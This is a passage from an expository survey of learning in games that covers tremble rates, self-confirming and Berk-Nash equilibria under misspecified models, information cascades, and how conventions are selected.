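For y between 1/2 and 2/3, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If responders are less than 5.8 times as noisy as proposers, the forces never balance, and the population moves to low offers that everyone accepts. If they are noisier than that, high offers can last. At a ratio of ten, about 53 percent of responders would accept a low offer at the stable balance. Proposers there are right that low offers are too risky, so they are not superstitious. The responders' plan to refuse low offers survives, and it almost never lowers their payoffs.

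The direction of the noise matters too. If an accepted low offer paid the proposer 5, low offers would be worth 2.5 when half of the responders accept, which is more than the 2 from a high offer. Noise that pulls y towards one half would then undermine high offers, however noisy the responders were. Gale and colleagues warn against treating the specific offer of 9 as meaningful, because other assumptions about the noise give different offers.

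There is reason to expect responders to be noisier than proposers. People pay less attention when less is at stake, and near the backward-induction outcome it hardly matters which offers a responder plans to refuse. In the simulations that tied each population's noise to its stakes, responders ended up two to three and a half times as noisy as proposers, and the usual offer was again 9.

The result also requires people to respond weakly to small differences in payoff. With experience, Jehiel and Samet's players take the better action however slight its advantage, so responders learn to accept low offers even when those offers are rare. Under the replicator dynamics, an advantage of order ε moves the population toward the better action only at a rate of order ε, and noise of the same order can cancel that movement. Gale and colleagues agree that rare large shocks should bring about backward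 induction over even longer periods, but they doubt that laboratory experiments last nearly long enough.

### Where tremble rates come from

If relative tremble rates decide the outcome, a theory that doesn't restrict them can justify almost any result. Fudenberg and He (2016), in *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games*, derived restrictions on them from the players' reasons to experiment. In a signalling game, a sender who knows their own type chooses an action, and a receiver who sees only the action responds. In their introductory example, the two types are equally common, and staying out gives either type a payoff of 0. Going in gives the high type 2 if the receiver is welcoming and −2 if not, while the low type gets 1 if the receiver is welcoming and −3 if not. The receiver wants to welcome anyone who is more than one-third likely to be the high type.

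In one equilibrium, everybody stays out because receivers would assume that anyone who entered was probably the low type. If nobody enters, no evidence contradicts this assumption. If both types experiment, starting from the same beliefs, the high type finds another trial worthwhile whenever the low type does, because its payoff from entering is always exactly 1 higher. The high type therefore stops later, if at all. Receivers who meet enough experimenters see at least as many high types as low ones, and become welcoming. Fudenberg and He calculate that when senders start out slightly pessimistic, both types stay out forever if they care only about the current period, but the high type eventually enters and is welcomed if the discount factor is at least 0.92.

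Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Player-Compatible Equilibrium*, extended the idea from types to players. Player A is more compatible with an action than player B if the action is strictly best for A whenever it is at least as good as any alternative for B, given the same behaviour by everyone else. The theory requires A to tremble onto the action at least as often as B. Unlike Myerson's proper equilibrium, this condition compares the trembles of different players, and it does not require the less likely trembles to be vanishingly rare relative to the others.

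The comparison matters when a third party has to guess who trembled. Suppose people on two sides of a market decide whether to pay a cost to form links with active people on the other side. If those with low costs also make the most valuable partners, the only player-compatible outcome is that everybody is active, because most of the experimenters whom others meet are worth linking with. If those with high costs make the better partners, it is also player-compatible for everybody to stay inactive. Trembling-hand perfection and proper equilibrium treat the two cases alike.

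This derivation covers games in which a player who tries an action learns all its consequences, and no other player can prevent this. It does not cover Hammurabi's witness, because a witness who is willing to lie learns nothing about the consequences of lying until somebody commits a crime.

### Senders who stopped looking

Fudenberg and Vespa (2019), in *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, tested whether false beliefs last when people lack evidence. In their game, a sender is equally likely to be Red or Blue and chooses In or Out. Out pays 15. After In, a receiver who doesn't know the sender's colour chooses square or triangle. In pays a Red sender 20 or 16, depending on the receiver's choice, so Red should always choose it. It pays a Blue sender 18 after a square but 5 after a triangle, so Blue should choose it only if the chance of a square is more than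 about 77 percent. Since Red senders choose In, the receiver's best response is square, and in the only Nash equilibrium Blue senders choose In as well.

Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played 120 periods with changing partners. They knew their own payoffs but not those of the other role, and a sender who chose Out did not see what the receiver would have done. In some sessions senders drew a new colour every period, and in others they kept one colour throughout. Senders whose colour changed learned about receivers whenever they were Red, without giving up any payoff. Permanent Blue senders could learn only by taking a risk, so a false belief could keep them choosing Out, and they would then see nothing to correct it.

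In the last 20 periods, receivers chose square more than 95 percent of the time, and every Red sender chose In. Of the 45 permanent Blue senders, 49 percent chose Out in all of these periods, compared with 33 percent of the 45 senders whose colours changed, counting only the periods when they were Blue. In regressions that add 19 more senders with changing colours, permanent Blue senders were about 18 percentage points less likely to choose In. Participants could have the computer repeat one choice for the rest of the session. The permanent Blue senders who did this with Out had seen a median of 1.5 receiver choices by then, compared with 51 for those who did it with In.

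Missing evidence can't explain every choice of Out, because a third of the senders whose colours changed also chose Out when Blue, despite having plenty of evidence. Calculating the expected payoffs for senders in an additional treatment made no difference. Fudenberg and Vespa think risk aversion probably explains some of these choices, since a triangle, even if rare, leaves a Blue sender 10 worse off than staying out.

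The permanent Blue senders who gave up early had an understandable reason. In the first 20 periods, receivers chose square only about 80 percent of the time, so In was worth about 15.5 to a Blue sender, barely more than the safe 15. By the end it was worth about 17.4, because receivers had learned from the Red senders, but anyone who had stopped choosing In could not see the change.

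## Can trembles rescue a learner whose model of the world is wrong?

The entrant, the bandit player and Hammurabi's witness all considered the truth possible, and more evidence would have corrected their beliefs. A learner with a misspecified model starts from a set of theories that leaves out the truth, so no amount of data will lead the learner to it. For example, someone may assume that income tax has a single rate and use every tax bill to estimate that rate, when the actual rate rises with income.

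In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) built a general theory of learners whose model of the world is wrong. One of their examples formalises a story from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then watches a second one. The two performances are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the feedback has no effect. But the instructor takes the first performance as the student's level and attributes any change to the feedback. If the instructor criticises below-average performances and praises the rest, students improve by 0.8 on average after criticism and get worse by 0.8 after praise. The instructor concludes that criticism works and praise does harm, and starts to criticise some good performances too.

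This instructor uses both kinds of feedback all the time, so no action is untried. More generally, Esponda and Pouzo argue that a learner with a misspecified model can hold wrong beliefs, which depend on the learner's own behaviour, even if experimentation never stops. Suppose the instructor trembles, choosing the feedback at random in 1 percent of cases. These cases are a fair experiment, in which the average change is zero after either praise or criticism. But the instructor estimates the effect of criticism from all cases, so the estimate falls only from 0.80 to 0.79.

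### The best of the wrong theories

In 1966 the statistician R. H. Berk worked out what a learner with a misspecified model comes to believe when its actions do not affect the data. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, illustrate the result with a fair coin and a learner that thinks the chance of heads must be 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 0.6 against 0.3 by (0.6 × 0.4)⁵⁰ / (0.3 × 0.7)⁵⁰, or about 800. With enough tosses, the learner becomes certain that the chance of heads is 0.6.

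The measure of fit behind this result is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of each outcome's true probability divided by its probability under the theory, then averages over outcomes using the true probabilities. The divergence is zero for a theory that gives every outcome its true probability and positive for any other. Beliefs concentrate on the theories in the learner's model that have the smallest divergence.

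When the learner's actions affect the data, they also affect which theory fits best. Let K(θ, a) be the divergence of theory θ on the results of action a. A learner who takes each action a with frequency σ(a) comes to believe in the theories that minimise

Σ σ(a)·K(θ, a).

In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each player best responds to a belief that gives positive probability only to theories that minimise this sum. If the model includes the truth, the minimum is zero and the equilibrium is self-confirming. If the model excludes the truth, the minimum can be positive, and players can then be wrong about the results of actions they take regularly.

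*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) studies where learning with a wrong model can end. In one example, a seller produces 1 or 2 units, and a competitor who sees this then also produces 1 or 2. The seller wrongly believes that the competitor chooses without seeing the seller's output. If the seller produces a units and the competitor produces y, the seller earns a(4.5 − a − y).

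| Seller's output | Chance that the competitor produces 2 | Seller's true average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2.33 |

Producing 2 is better. But suppose the seller has been producing 1 and has seen the competitor produce 2 two thirds of the time. The seller thinks this share would be the same whatever it did, so it expects to earn only 2 × (4.5 − 2 − 5/3) ≈ 1.67 from producing 2, and it keeps producing 1. If the seller believes that the competitor produces 2 with probability q, it expects 2.5 − q from producing 1 and 3 − 2q from producing 2, so it prefers producing 1 whenever q is above one half.

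Now let the seller produce 2 by mistake with probability ε. The competitor then produces 2 with overall frequency 2/3 − ε/3. This is above one half for every ε below one half, so even a tremble rate of 40 percent would leave the seller intending to produce 1. If the seller sorted its records by its own output, it would see the competitor's reaction at once, but its model gives it no reason to do so.

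The same calculation works for any learner who usually takes action a and trembles onto action b. The best-fitting theory minimises

(1 − ε)·K(θ, a) + ε·K(θ, b).

When ε is small, even a slight advantage in the first term outweighs a large one in the second. In the limit, the results of trembles matter only for choosing between theories that fit the usual action equally well. That was enough for learners with a correct model, because no theory can fit the usual action better than the truth. The seller's model contains only one best-fitting theory, q = 2/3, so trembles don't change which theory the seller settles on in the limit.

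### Mistakes that fade with time

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They assume that players observe small random shocks to their payoffs before choosing, so that behaviour changes smoothly with beliefs. According to the survey, as these shocks shrink to zero, equilibria with shocks can converge only to Berk-Nash equilibria without them. False beliefs can therefore persist as this kind of noise vanishes.

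The converse, that learning can reach every Berk-Nash equilibrium, fails if players always optimise exactly. Esponda and Pouzo recover it by letting players choose actions whose expected payoff is below the best available by at most some amount, which shrinks to zero over time. Players who start out convinced that the equilibrium actions are right can keep choosing them until the evidence of a loss is strong enough. Meanwhile, these choices produce data that players interpret as increasingly confirming that the actions are right. For every Berk-Nash equilibrium of the game with payoff shocks, there are starting beliefs and a pattern of vanishing mistakes that lead to it with probability one. The result requires that players care only about the current period and that their best-fitting theories make the same predictions about the results of the actions taken.

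These mistakes have the opposite effect to a tremble, which moves a player away from an action. A player who tolerates small losses can keep taking an action until the data support it. Because the theorem covers both good and bad equilibria, vanishing mistakes of this kind do not rule out the bad ones.

### A government that blames debt for low growth

In the seller's case, too few trembles enter the estimate to matter. *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2014) describes a government for which the evidence from trembles itself supports the wrong action.

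In each period, the government chooses austerity or expansion, and growth is high or low with equal probability regardless of the choice. Debt is high only if the government expands and growth is low. High growth is worth 1 to the government, and expansion is worth κ because it pays for social programmes. Debt doesn't matter to the government. Since policy has no effect on growth, expansion is better for every κ above zero.

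Low growth causes high debt, but the government believes that high debt causes low growth. It therefore predicts growth under a policy by combining how policy affects debt with how growth varies with debt. It takes the frequencies for both relationships from accurate records.

This calculation requires the frequency of high debt after expansion, which is undefined (0/0) if the government never expands. Spiegler therefore includes trembles in his definition of equilibrium. Suppose the decision maker takes every action with positive probability, but takes any action it considers inferior with probability at most ε. A personal equilibrium is a limit of such behaviour as ε goes to zero. An equilibrium is needed even with a single decision maker, because the government's past choices affect how growth appears to vary with debt, which in turn affects its next choice.

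Suppose the government intends austerity and expands by mistake in 1 percent of 10,000 periods. On average its records look like this.

| | High growth, low debt | Low growth, low debt | Low growth, high debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austerity | 4,950 | 4,950 | 0 |
| Expansion | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Debt was low in 9,950 periods, and growth was high in 5,000 of them, or 50.25 percent. Debt was high in the other 50 periods, and growth was low in all of them. Austerity always keeps debt low, while expansion does so only half the time. The government therefore expects a 50.25 percent chance of high growth from austerity and about 25 percent from expansion. If κ is 0.2, it values austerity at about 0.50 and expansion at about 0.45, so it chooses austerity, although the true values are 0.5 for austerity and 0.7 for expansion.

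All 50 high-debt periods come from trembles. Without them, the government would have no evidence about growth under high debt, and could just as well believe that high debt doesn't affect growth. With them, it learns the true frequencies but draws a false conclusion from them.

For the general case, let p be the frequency of expansion. Debt is low in a share 1 − p/2 of all periods, and growth is high in half of all periods, always with low debt. The chance of high growth when debt is low is therefore

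(1/2) / (1 − p/2) = 1/(2 − p),

and when debt is high it is 0. The government values austerity at 1/(2 − p) and expansion at κ + ½ × 1/(2 − p), so it prefers austerity when κ is below 1/(2(2 − p)).

- At p = 0 the threshold is 1/4. Austerity is therefore the equilibrium if κ is below 1/4.
- At p = 1 the threshold is 1/2. Expansion is the equilibrium if κ is above 1/2.
- In between, the government must be indifferent, which gives p = 2 − 1/(2κ). If κ is 1/3, for instance, it expands half the time.

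Spiegler attaches the weight to growth instead of expansion, which turns the thresholds into their reciprocals, 4 and 2.

The threshold rises with p, so austerity looks better the more often the government expands. Each expansion in a low-growth period moves that period into the high-debt group, which raises the share of high growth among the remaining low-debt periods. More frequent trembles would therefore make the government slightly more attached to austerity.

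Spiegler's medical example has the same structure. A patient considers a drug that has side effects and doesn't improve health. Taking the drug raises the level of a chemical in the blood, and so does an improvement in health. The patient believes that the chemical causes good health. The patient always takes the drug as long as the side effects reduce the patient's payoff by less than 1/4, if good health is worth 1 and comes half the time, and the chemical is low only when the patient is ill and off the drug. Forgetting a few doses during an illness is enough to convince the patient that stopping is dangerous.

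### Would the learner not notice?

The table shows that growth was high half the time under either policy, which is all the government needs to know. Spiegler suggests how the government could miss this. Suppose every record lacks either the policy or the growth rate. The government learns how policy relates to debt and how debt relates to growth, but never sees policy and growth together. If it fills in the missing growth rates by drawing from past periods with the same level of debt, it arrives at exactly the beliefs described above. More trembles would add more incomplete records, but the government needs records that show policy and growth for the same period.

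The assumption is harder to defend when the learner has complete records. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that a belief in a Berk-Nash equilibrium only has to fit better than the alternatives in the model, even if the player's own data contradict it. It also notes that only the outside analyst considers that the model may be wrong. Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge in their survey that people often know their models are approximations, and say that research on how such people choose and revise their models is still emerging. The equilibria are most convincing for biases that people don't recognise in themselves, such as the instructor's.

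### Where learning settles and where it doesn't

Learning cannot settle at some Berk-Nash equilibria. If someone watching a fair coin believes the chance of heads must be either 0.25 or 0.75, the two theories fit equally well. Random runs of heads and tails then swing the observer's belief forever between near certainty of one theory and near certainty of the other. A learner in this position may become so sure of a rival theory that it abandons its usual action.

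Fudenberg and colleagues show that, for this reason, learning can converge only to a uniform Berk-Nash equilibrium, where the action is a best response whichever of the best-fitting theories the learner comes to believe. If some of these theories agree about the action and differ only about other actions, the action need only be a best response to one belief over those theories. The result holds however patient the learner is.

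In one example, a seller can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Customers' maximum prices are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller believes they are spread evenly either from 0 to 8 or from 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The low range predicts 3/8 and the high range 5/8, so both fit equally well. Charging 5 is the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, but it isn't uniform, because the best price is 5 under the high range and 4 under the low range. Sooner or later a run of poor sales convinces the seller that the low range is right, and the price drops to 4.

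A price of 4 earns 3 per customer on average, compared with 2.5 at 5. But three quarters of customers buy at 4, exactly as the high range predicts, so the seller goes back to 5. Trembling evenly over all five prices would not help either, because sales at 3 and 4 favour the high range just as strongly as sales at 6 and 7 favour the low one.

An equilibrium is more durable if its action is strictly best under every best-fitting theory. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a learner then settles on that action with probability arbitrarily close to one, provided its beliefs start close enough to those theories. The seller who produces too little is in such an equilibrium, and high output is another. Learning has a positive chance of ending at either from any starting belief that allows for all values of q. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) narrows the possible end points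 further for models with a continuum of theories.

Randomness built into the learning rule does not remove the problem. Under Thompson sampling, a learner draws one theory at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that theory were true. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses a case in which this learner ends up in one of two strict Berk-Nash equilibria, each with a definite probability. The random draws influence which equilibrium the learner reaches, but they stop mattering once the learner is nearly certain of one theory.

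Sometimes no single action can last. In another example from Esponda and Pouzo, a seller chooses between prices of 2 and 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The seller thinks demand is a straight line, but the lines it considers are too flat to fit both points. A seller who always charged 2 would expect to sell 10 units at a price of 10, earning 100, so it would try the higher price. A seller who always charged 10 would conclude that 2 was better. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 10 in one period out of 36.

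Trembles merely replace some of these deliberate errors. If the seller charged 10 by accident in 1 percent of periods, it would still charge 10 on purpose often enough to bring the total to one period in 36. If accidents alone exceeded one in 36, the seller would always intend to charge 2, but the accidents would cost it at least as much as the deliberate errors had.

Even when the learner keeps changing actions, the share of time spent on each may settle. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, show that if the shares settle, they form a Berk-Nash equilibrium, provided that the learner cares only about the current period and the best-fitting theories agree about the actions in use. Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, prove that with two actions the shares converge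 to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, except in special cases where theories tie. They also give an example with more actions in which the shares never settle.

### Does competition remove the wrong model?

If trembles cannot correct a wrong model, rivals with a better one may drive out the people who hold it. He and Libgober examine this possibility in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (2020, latest version 2025). In their theory, members of two groups with different models meet at random to play a game. Each person adopts the best-fitting belief within their own model and chooses a best response to it. A model spreads if the people who hold it earn higher actual payoffs than the others.

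Their leading example is a market in which two firms choose their outputs simultaneously. Suppose the price exceeds the unit cost by 12 minus total output, on average. Firms with the correct model produce 4 each and earn 4 × (12 − 8) = 16. Now a few firms arrive that think an extra unit lowers the price by only half as much as it really does. They estimate the rest of the demand curve from market prices. Their error leads them to produce 6. A firm with the correct model recognises such an opponent and does best by cutting its output to 3. The newcomer then earns 6 × (12 − 9) = 18, more than the 16 that correct firms earn against each other, so the wrong model spreads.

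The misperception raises a firm's profit because it works like a commitment to high output, and better-informed opponents respond by producing less. This advantage depends on opponents being able to tell who holds which model. If nobody can, each firm has to choose one output against everybody. Firms with the correct model then choose the most profitable output, so no firm with a wrong model can earn more. He and Libgober also find models that do badly when rare but well when common, because matches between people who share the model produce data that lead them to more profitable beliefs.

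The debt-fearing government has no opponent to intimidate, and a government that understood growth would earn κ more in every period, so competition on actual payoffs would favour the government that understood growth. But such a government must exist, and somebody must compare what the two achieve. He and Libgober also assume that models spread or shrink much more slowly than people learn, so a wrong model could guide choices for a long time before it disappeared.

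### When trembles are enough

Trembles can sometimes help a learner whose model is misspecified. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a central bank either lets its currency float or pegs it to the dollar. A boom is worth 1 under a floating currency and 1.5 under a peg, but a peg can provoke a speculative attack, which lowers the payoff by 1. The true chance of a boom is 50 percent with a floating currency and 83 percent with a peg. The bank wrongly considers only two possibilities, either 33 percent with a floating currency and 67 percent with a peg, or 67 and 100 percent. The true chance of an attack on a peg is 10 percent, and the bank considers either 10 or 90 percent possible.

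A peg is worth 1.15 on average and a floating currency 0.5. But a bank that is nearly certain of the 90 percent figure for attacks lets the currency float. It may do so forever, because a floating currency is never attacked and both figures for attacks therefore fit the bank's experience equally well. Trembles can break this tie, since a few accidental pegs would show that attacks are rare. The bank would then value a peg at 0.9 or more and a floating currency at no more than 0.67 under either of its theories about booms. It would choose the peg but remain wrong about how often booms occur.

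A learner's model does not have to be right for trembles to work. But among the theories that fit the usual action equally well, the one that best fits the results of trembles must rank the actions correctly. The bank meets this condition because it lacks data about attacks but interprets such data correctly when they arrive. The government also lacks data about expansion, but when trembles supply them, it mistakes the effect of low growth for its cause, so trembles do not correct its error.

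## Do trembles break a herd that copies the wrong choice?

People whose model of the world is correct can still get stuck if they see what others choose but not how those choices turn out. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee modelled people who choose one after another, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch did so separately in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*. Each person has some private information, called a signal, and sees all earlier choices. At some point the earlier choices outweigh any one person's signal, and from then on everyone rationally ignores their own signal and copies. This is an information cascade, or more loosely a herd. Members of a herd copy because they think the others knew something. Unlike players who follow a convention, they gain nothing from matching each other.

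*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes Banerjee's version, in which the right choice is a single number between 0 and 1 and only an exact match is rewarded. Some people have no signal, and the rest don't know whether theirs is the truth or pure noise. An earlier person's number may be exactly right, so copying it is better than choosing a number close to it. As a result, everyone can settle on a wrong number.

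### Two customers and a coin

The two-action version is easier to calculate. A product is equally likely to be good or bad. Customers want to buy it if it is good and decline if it is bad. Each has a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. Suppose the product is good.

The first customer follows their signal, so the second can work out what it was. If the second customer's signal agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second customer tosses a coin. After two customers, the probabilities are

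- both buy: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595
- both decline: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195
- they differ: 0.21.

After two purchases, the third customer puts the odds that the product is good at 0.595 to 0.195, or about 3 to 1. A bad signal multiplies these odds by 3/7, which leaves 1.3 to 1, so the third customer buys whatever their signal. This purchase reveals nothing about the signal, so the fourth customer faces the same odds and buys too, and so does everyone after that. Two refusals start a herd of refusals in the same way. If the first two customers differ, their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh. The chance that no herd has begun after three pairs is 0.21³, or less than 1 percent, and the final chance of a wrong herd is

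0.195 / (1 − 0.21) = 0.195/0.79 ≈ 24.7 percent.

A customer who saw nobody else's choice would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so seeing the choices of a million predecessors improves the odds by only about five percentage points. If customers could see each other's signals, almost all of them would eventually choose correctly. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that customers who see only choices get less than half of this possible improvement, however accurate the signals are.

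### Why later customers ignore a tremble

Now suppose each customer, with probability ε, does the opposite of what they intended. Everyone knows ε, but nobody can tell which choices were trembles. Suppose also that the product is good and a herd is declining it when one customer buys.

Everyone in the herd intends to decline whatever their signal, so this purchase had probability ε whether the product is good or bad. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ε/ε = 1, and the next customer declines as before. This holds for any number of accidental purchases and any ε above zero. Here too, trembles replace an undefined 0/0 with a definite ratio, but that ratio leaves customers' beliefs about the product unchanged.

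Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, proved in general that background "crazy" or trembling decisions do not affect long-run learning. They also showed that wrong herds can arise only if there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be. Without that limit, someone eventually gets a signal strong enough to make them leave a wrong herd, and their choice, unlike a tremble, informs the people who come later.

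Public information can easily break a herd that withstands any number of trembles, because the evidence behind the herd is worth only slightly more than one person's signal. If a magazine published a favourable test of the product that was as reliable as one customer's signal, the odds against the product would fall from about 3:1 to 1.3:1, and customers with good signals would start to buy.

### Noise before the herd begins

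Trembles matter more while customers are still following their own signals. The second customer no longer faces a tie, because the first customer's choice might have been a tremble and is therefore slightly less reliable than the second customer's own signal. For any ε above zero, the second customer follows that signal instead of tossing a coin. As ε shrinks to zero, the chance of a wrong herd therefore goes to

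0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 15.5 percent,

compared with 24.7 percent with the coin. Vanishing trembles prevent more than a third of wrong herds by breaking the tie, though they do nothing to end a herd that has started.

Subramanian (2014), in *The Impact of Observation and Action Errors on Informational Cascades*, presents joint work with Tho Le and Randall Berry on larger amounts of noise. Before a herd begins, each choice matches the product's true quality with probability

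a = 0.7(1 − ε) + 0.3ε.

If one choice leads the other by k, the odds in its favour are (a/(1 − a))ᵏ to 1. When signals are right 70 percent of the time, a herd begins once these odds exceed 7/3, because a contrary signal then cannot reverse them. The chance that the herd is wrong is 1 / (1 + (a/(1 − a))ᵏ), which gives the following results.

| Tremble rate | Lead that starts a herd | Chance of a wrong herd |
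|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 16.0% |
| 10% | 2 | 21.0% |
| 20% | 2 | 27.3% |
| 24% | 3 | 22.0% |
| 30% | 3 | 27.5% |

More noise usually makes a wrong herd more likely. But once the tremble rate reaches about 23.9 percent, a lead of two no longer outweighs a customer's own signal, so customers follow their own signals for longer. The chance of a wrong herd then drops from 30 to about 22 percent. Raising the tremble rate from 20 to 24 percent also increases the chance that a late customer chooses correctly from 63.6 to 64.6 percent, counting the customer's own trembles. With hardly any trembles, that chance would still be much higher, at about 84 percent.

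Errors in the public record of choices affect later customers in the same way as trembles, but nobody takes an action they didn't intend. According to *Information Cascades with Noise*, a website whose records are already unreliable can sometimes help all but a finite number of its customers by adding more errors. The paper compares this with hiding earlier choices from the first few customers, which also makes them rely on their own signals.

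The noise can also all go in one direction. Subramanian recalls a 1995 business book whose authors, according to a magazine report, bought about 10,000 copies to get it onto a bestseller list. *Impact of Fake Agents on Information Cascades* (2020) studies fake customers who always buy. If real customers know how common the fakes are, they give less weight to purchases but full weight to refusals, because fakes never refuse. In the 70 percent example, two purchases in a row start a buying herd as long as fakes make up less than about 31 percent of customers. Crossing that threshold raises the number of purchases needed to three and lowers the chance that a bad product attracts a buying herd from about 37 to 21 percent.

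### Deviators who use their own signals

A departure from the herd is informative if it depends on what the person knows. Suppose a share r of customers ignore the crowd and follow their own signals, and nobody else ever leaves the herd. While the herd is not buying, the chance of a purchase is 0.7r if the product is good and 0.3r if it is bad. However small r is, each purchase therefore multiplies the odds that the product is good by 7/3, as much as seeing the buyer's signal would. If random trembles also occur, a purchase still raises those odds, but by less.

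Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) prove in *How fragile are information cascades?* that people who follow their own signal can prevent permanent wrong herds. But these people are wrong 30 percent of the time, so with a constant r, at least 0.3r of all choices would always be wrong. Peres and colleagues find that the best policy is for person t to follow their own signal with probability c/t, where c is a constant. The number of people who do so still grows without limit, and the chance of a wrong choice shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

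Nobody in the herd has a selfish reason to follow this policy, since copying gives each person a better chance of being right. Overconfidence could lead some people to follow it anyway. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch in which occasional "entrepreneurs" overrate their own signals and act on them. These people are more likely to choose wrongly than if they had copied, but their choices give everyone after them better information.

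### When customers also see results

Trembles help once customers can see how earlier purchases turned out, because a purchase's result is equally informative whether or not the buyer meant to buy.

Suppose trembles are rare, a good product pleases 90 percent of buyers, a bad one pleases 10 percent, and buyers post honest reviews. The product is good, but the first two customers had bad signals, and a herd is now declining it. The odds against the product are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1. Then a customer buys by accident and is pleased. The purchase itself is still no evidence of quality, but the review multiplies the odds in favour by 9, to about 1.7 to 1. A customer with a good signal now buys and one with a bad signal declines, so one tremble has ended the herd.

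The accidental buyer has a 10 percent chance of being disappointed. If that happens, the odds against the product rise to 49 to 1, and it takes two pleased buyers to end the herd. But as long as ε stays fixed, reviews of accidental purchases eventually reveal the product's quality, just as a lone learner's trembles do.

As with a lone learner, only a mistakenly low opinion needs trembles to correct it. Conlon, Healy and Yoon point out that ratings can correct a herd that wrongly buys but not one that wrongly declines, and that if ratings are more reliable than signals, one or two bad ones can stop everybody from buying. In the example, a single bad review is enough. If the first customer buys and is disappointed, the odds that the product is good fall to 7/3 × 1/9, or about 0.26 to 1, so even a customer with a good signal declines, and without trembles nobody would ever buy it again. For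 a good product, the probability that the first customer buys and is disappointed is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 percent.

### Herds in the laboratory

In experiments, people see others' choices but not the results, and herds often break. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007) had students at Caltech and UCLA guess which of two urns the experimenters had picked. Each student privately saw the colour of one ball, which pointed to the right urn with probability 5/9 or 6/9. The students guessed in turn, each after seeing all earlier guesses. A right guess paid $1 and a wrong one 10 cents. The sequences had 20 or 40 guesses, more than in earlier experiments.

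In the working-paper version, Goeree and colleagues report that a herd formed in all 322 sequences but lasted to the end in only 25. The standard theory predicts one unbroken herd per sequence. Sequences averaged between 3 and 7.5 herds, depending on the treatment, and herds lasted between 2 and 8 guesses on average.

Overall, 84 percent of the students who broke a herd had drawn a ball that contradicted it. If the breaks had been random trembles, unrelated to the signals, this share would have been between a third and two thirds, depending on the treatment and on how many herds were right. A 1997 experiment by Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, with six guesses per sequence, shows the same pattern. People whose signal contradicted the herd went against it more than 25 percent of the time, while people whose signal supported it did so nearly 5 percent of the time.

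Other participants seem to have treated a break as somewhat informative. About three quarters of the guesses made directly after a break agreed with the guesser's own signal. After a wrong herd broke, the next herd was right in more than 21 percent of cases, while fewer than 6 percent of broken right herds were followed by a wrong one. Breaks therefore improved guesses on balance, although most wrong herds re-formed around the same wrong urn.

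Goeree and colleagues explain these results with a model in which costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If the better action has an expected payoff that is higher by d, a person takes the worse one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(λd)),

where a larger λ means fewer mistakes. In the product example with the coin, a customer whose signal contradicts the herd loses only 0.13 by leaving it, since they think the herd is right with probability 57 percent. A customer whose signal supports the herd loses 0.75. If λ is 5, the first leaves with probability 34 percent and the second with probability 2 percent. A departure is therefore good evidence of a contrary signal. Goeree and colleagues prove that, for any finite λ, beliefs converge to the truth with probability one.

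How mistakes vanish therefore determines how often customers end up wrong. With equally likely trembles, the chance of a wrong herd approaches 15.5 percent as ε goes to zero. If mistakes are instead less likely the more payoff they lose, the result depends on the order of the limits. For any fixed λ, however large, belief in the wrong choice eventually disappears as the number of customers grows. But if λ goes to infinity first, customers who face a tie still choose each action half the time, and the chance of a wrong herd is again 24.7 percent. On ties, at least, the students behaved more as equally likely trembles would predict, since 85 percent of those who should have been indifferent followed their own signal.

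## How is the limit taken when a whole population learns?

A population that follows a worse convention has enough information, unlike a herd, and it changes only if enough people tremble at about the same time. Theorists find out which conventions last by comparing how often trembles upset each one as ε goes to zero.

### Ten students and two computers

Mailath and colleagues illustrate their model with a dormitory of ten students, who each use one of two kinds of computer. The students meet at random in pairs and earn the payoffs of the A-or-B game: 2 each if both use computer A, 1 each if both use B, and nothing if their computers differ.

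In each period, every student chooses the computer with the higher average payoff against the other nine students' current computers, and keeps the old one if there is a tie. If k of the other nine use A, the average payoff is 2k/9 from A and (9 − k)/9 from B. A is therefore better if k is above 3, B is better if k is below 3, and they tie if k is 3.

Suppose everybody uses B and three students switch to A by accident. Each of the seven B users now sees three A users, which makes A and B equally good, so they keep B. The three A users each see only two others and go back to B. If four students switch instead, the remaining six each see four A users and switch to A, while the four each see three others and keep A because the choices are tied. Four trembles are therefore enough to upset the worse convention. Upsetting the better one takes seven, because at most three A users can remain.

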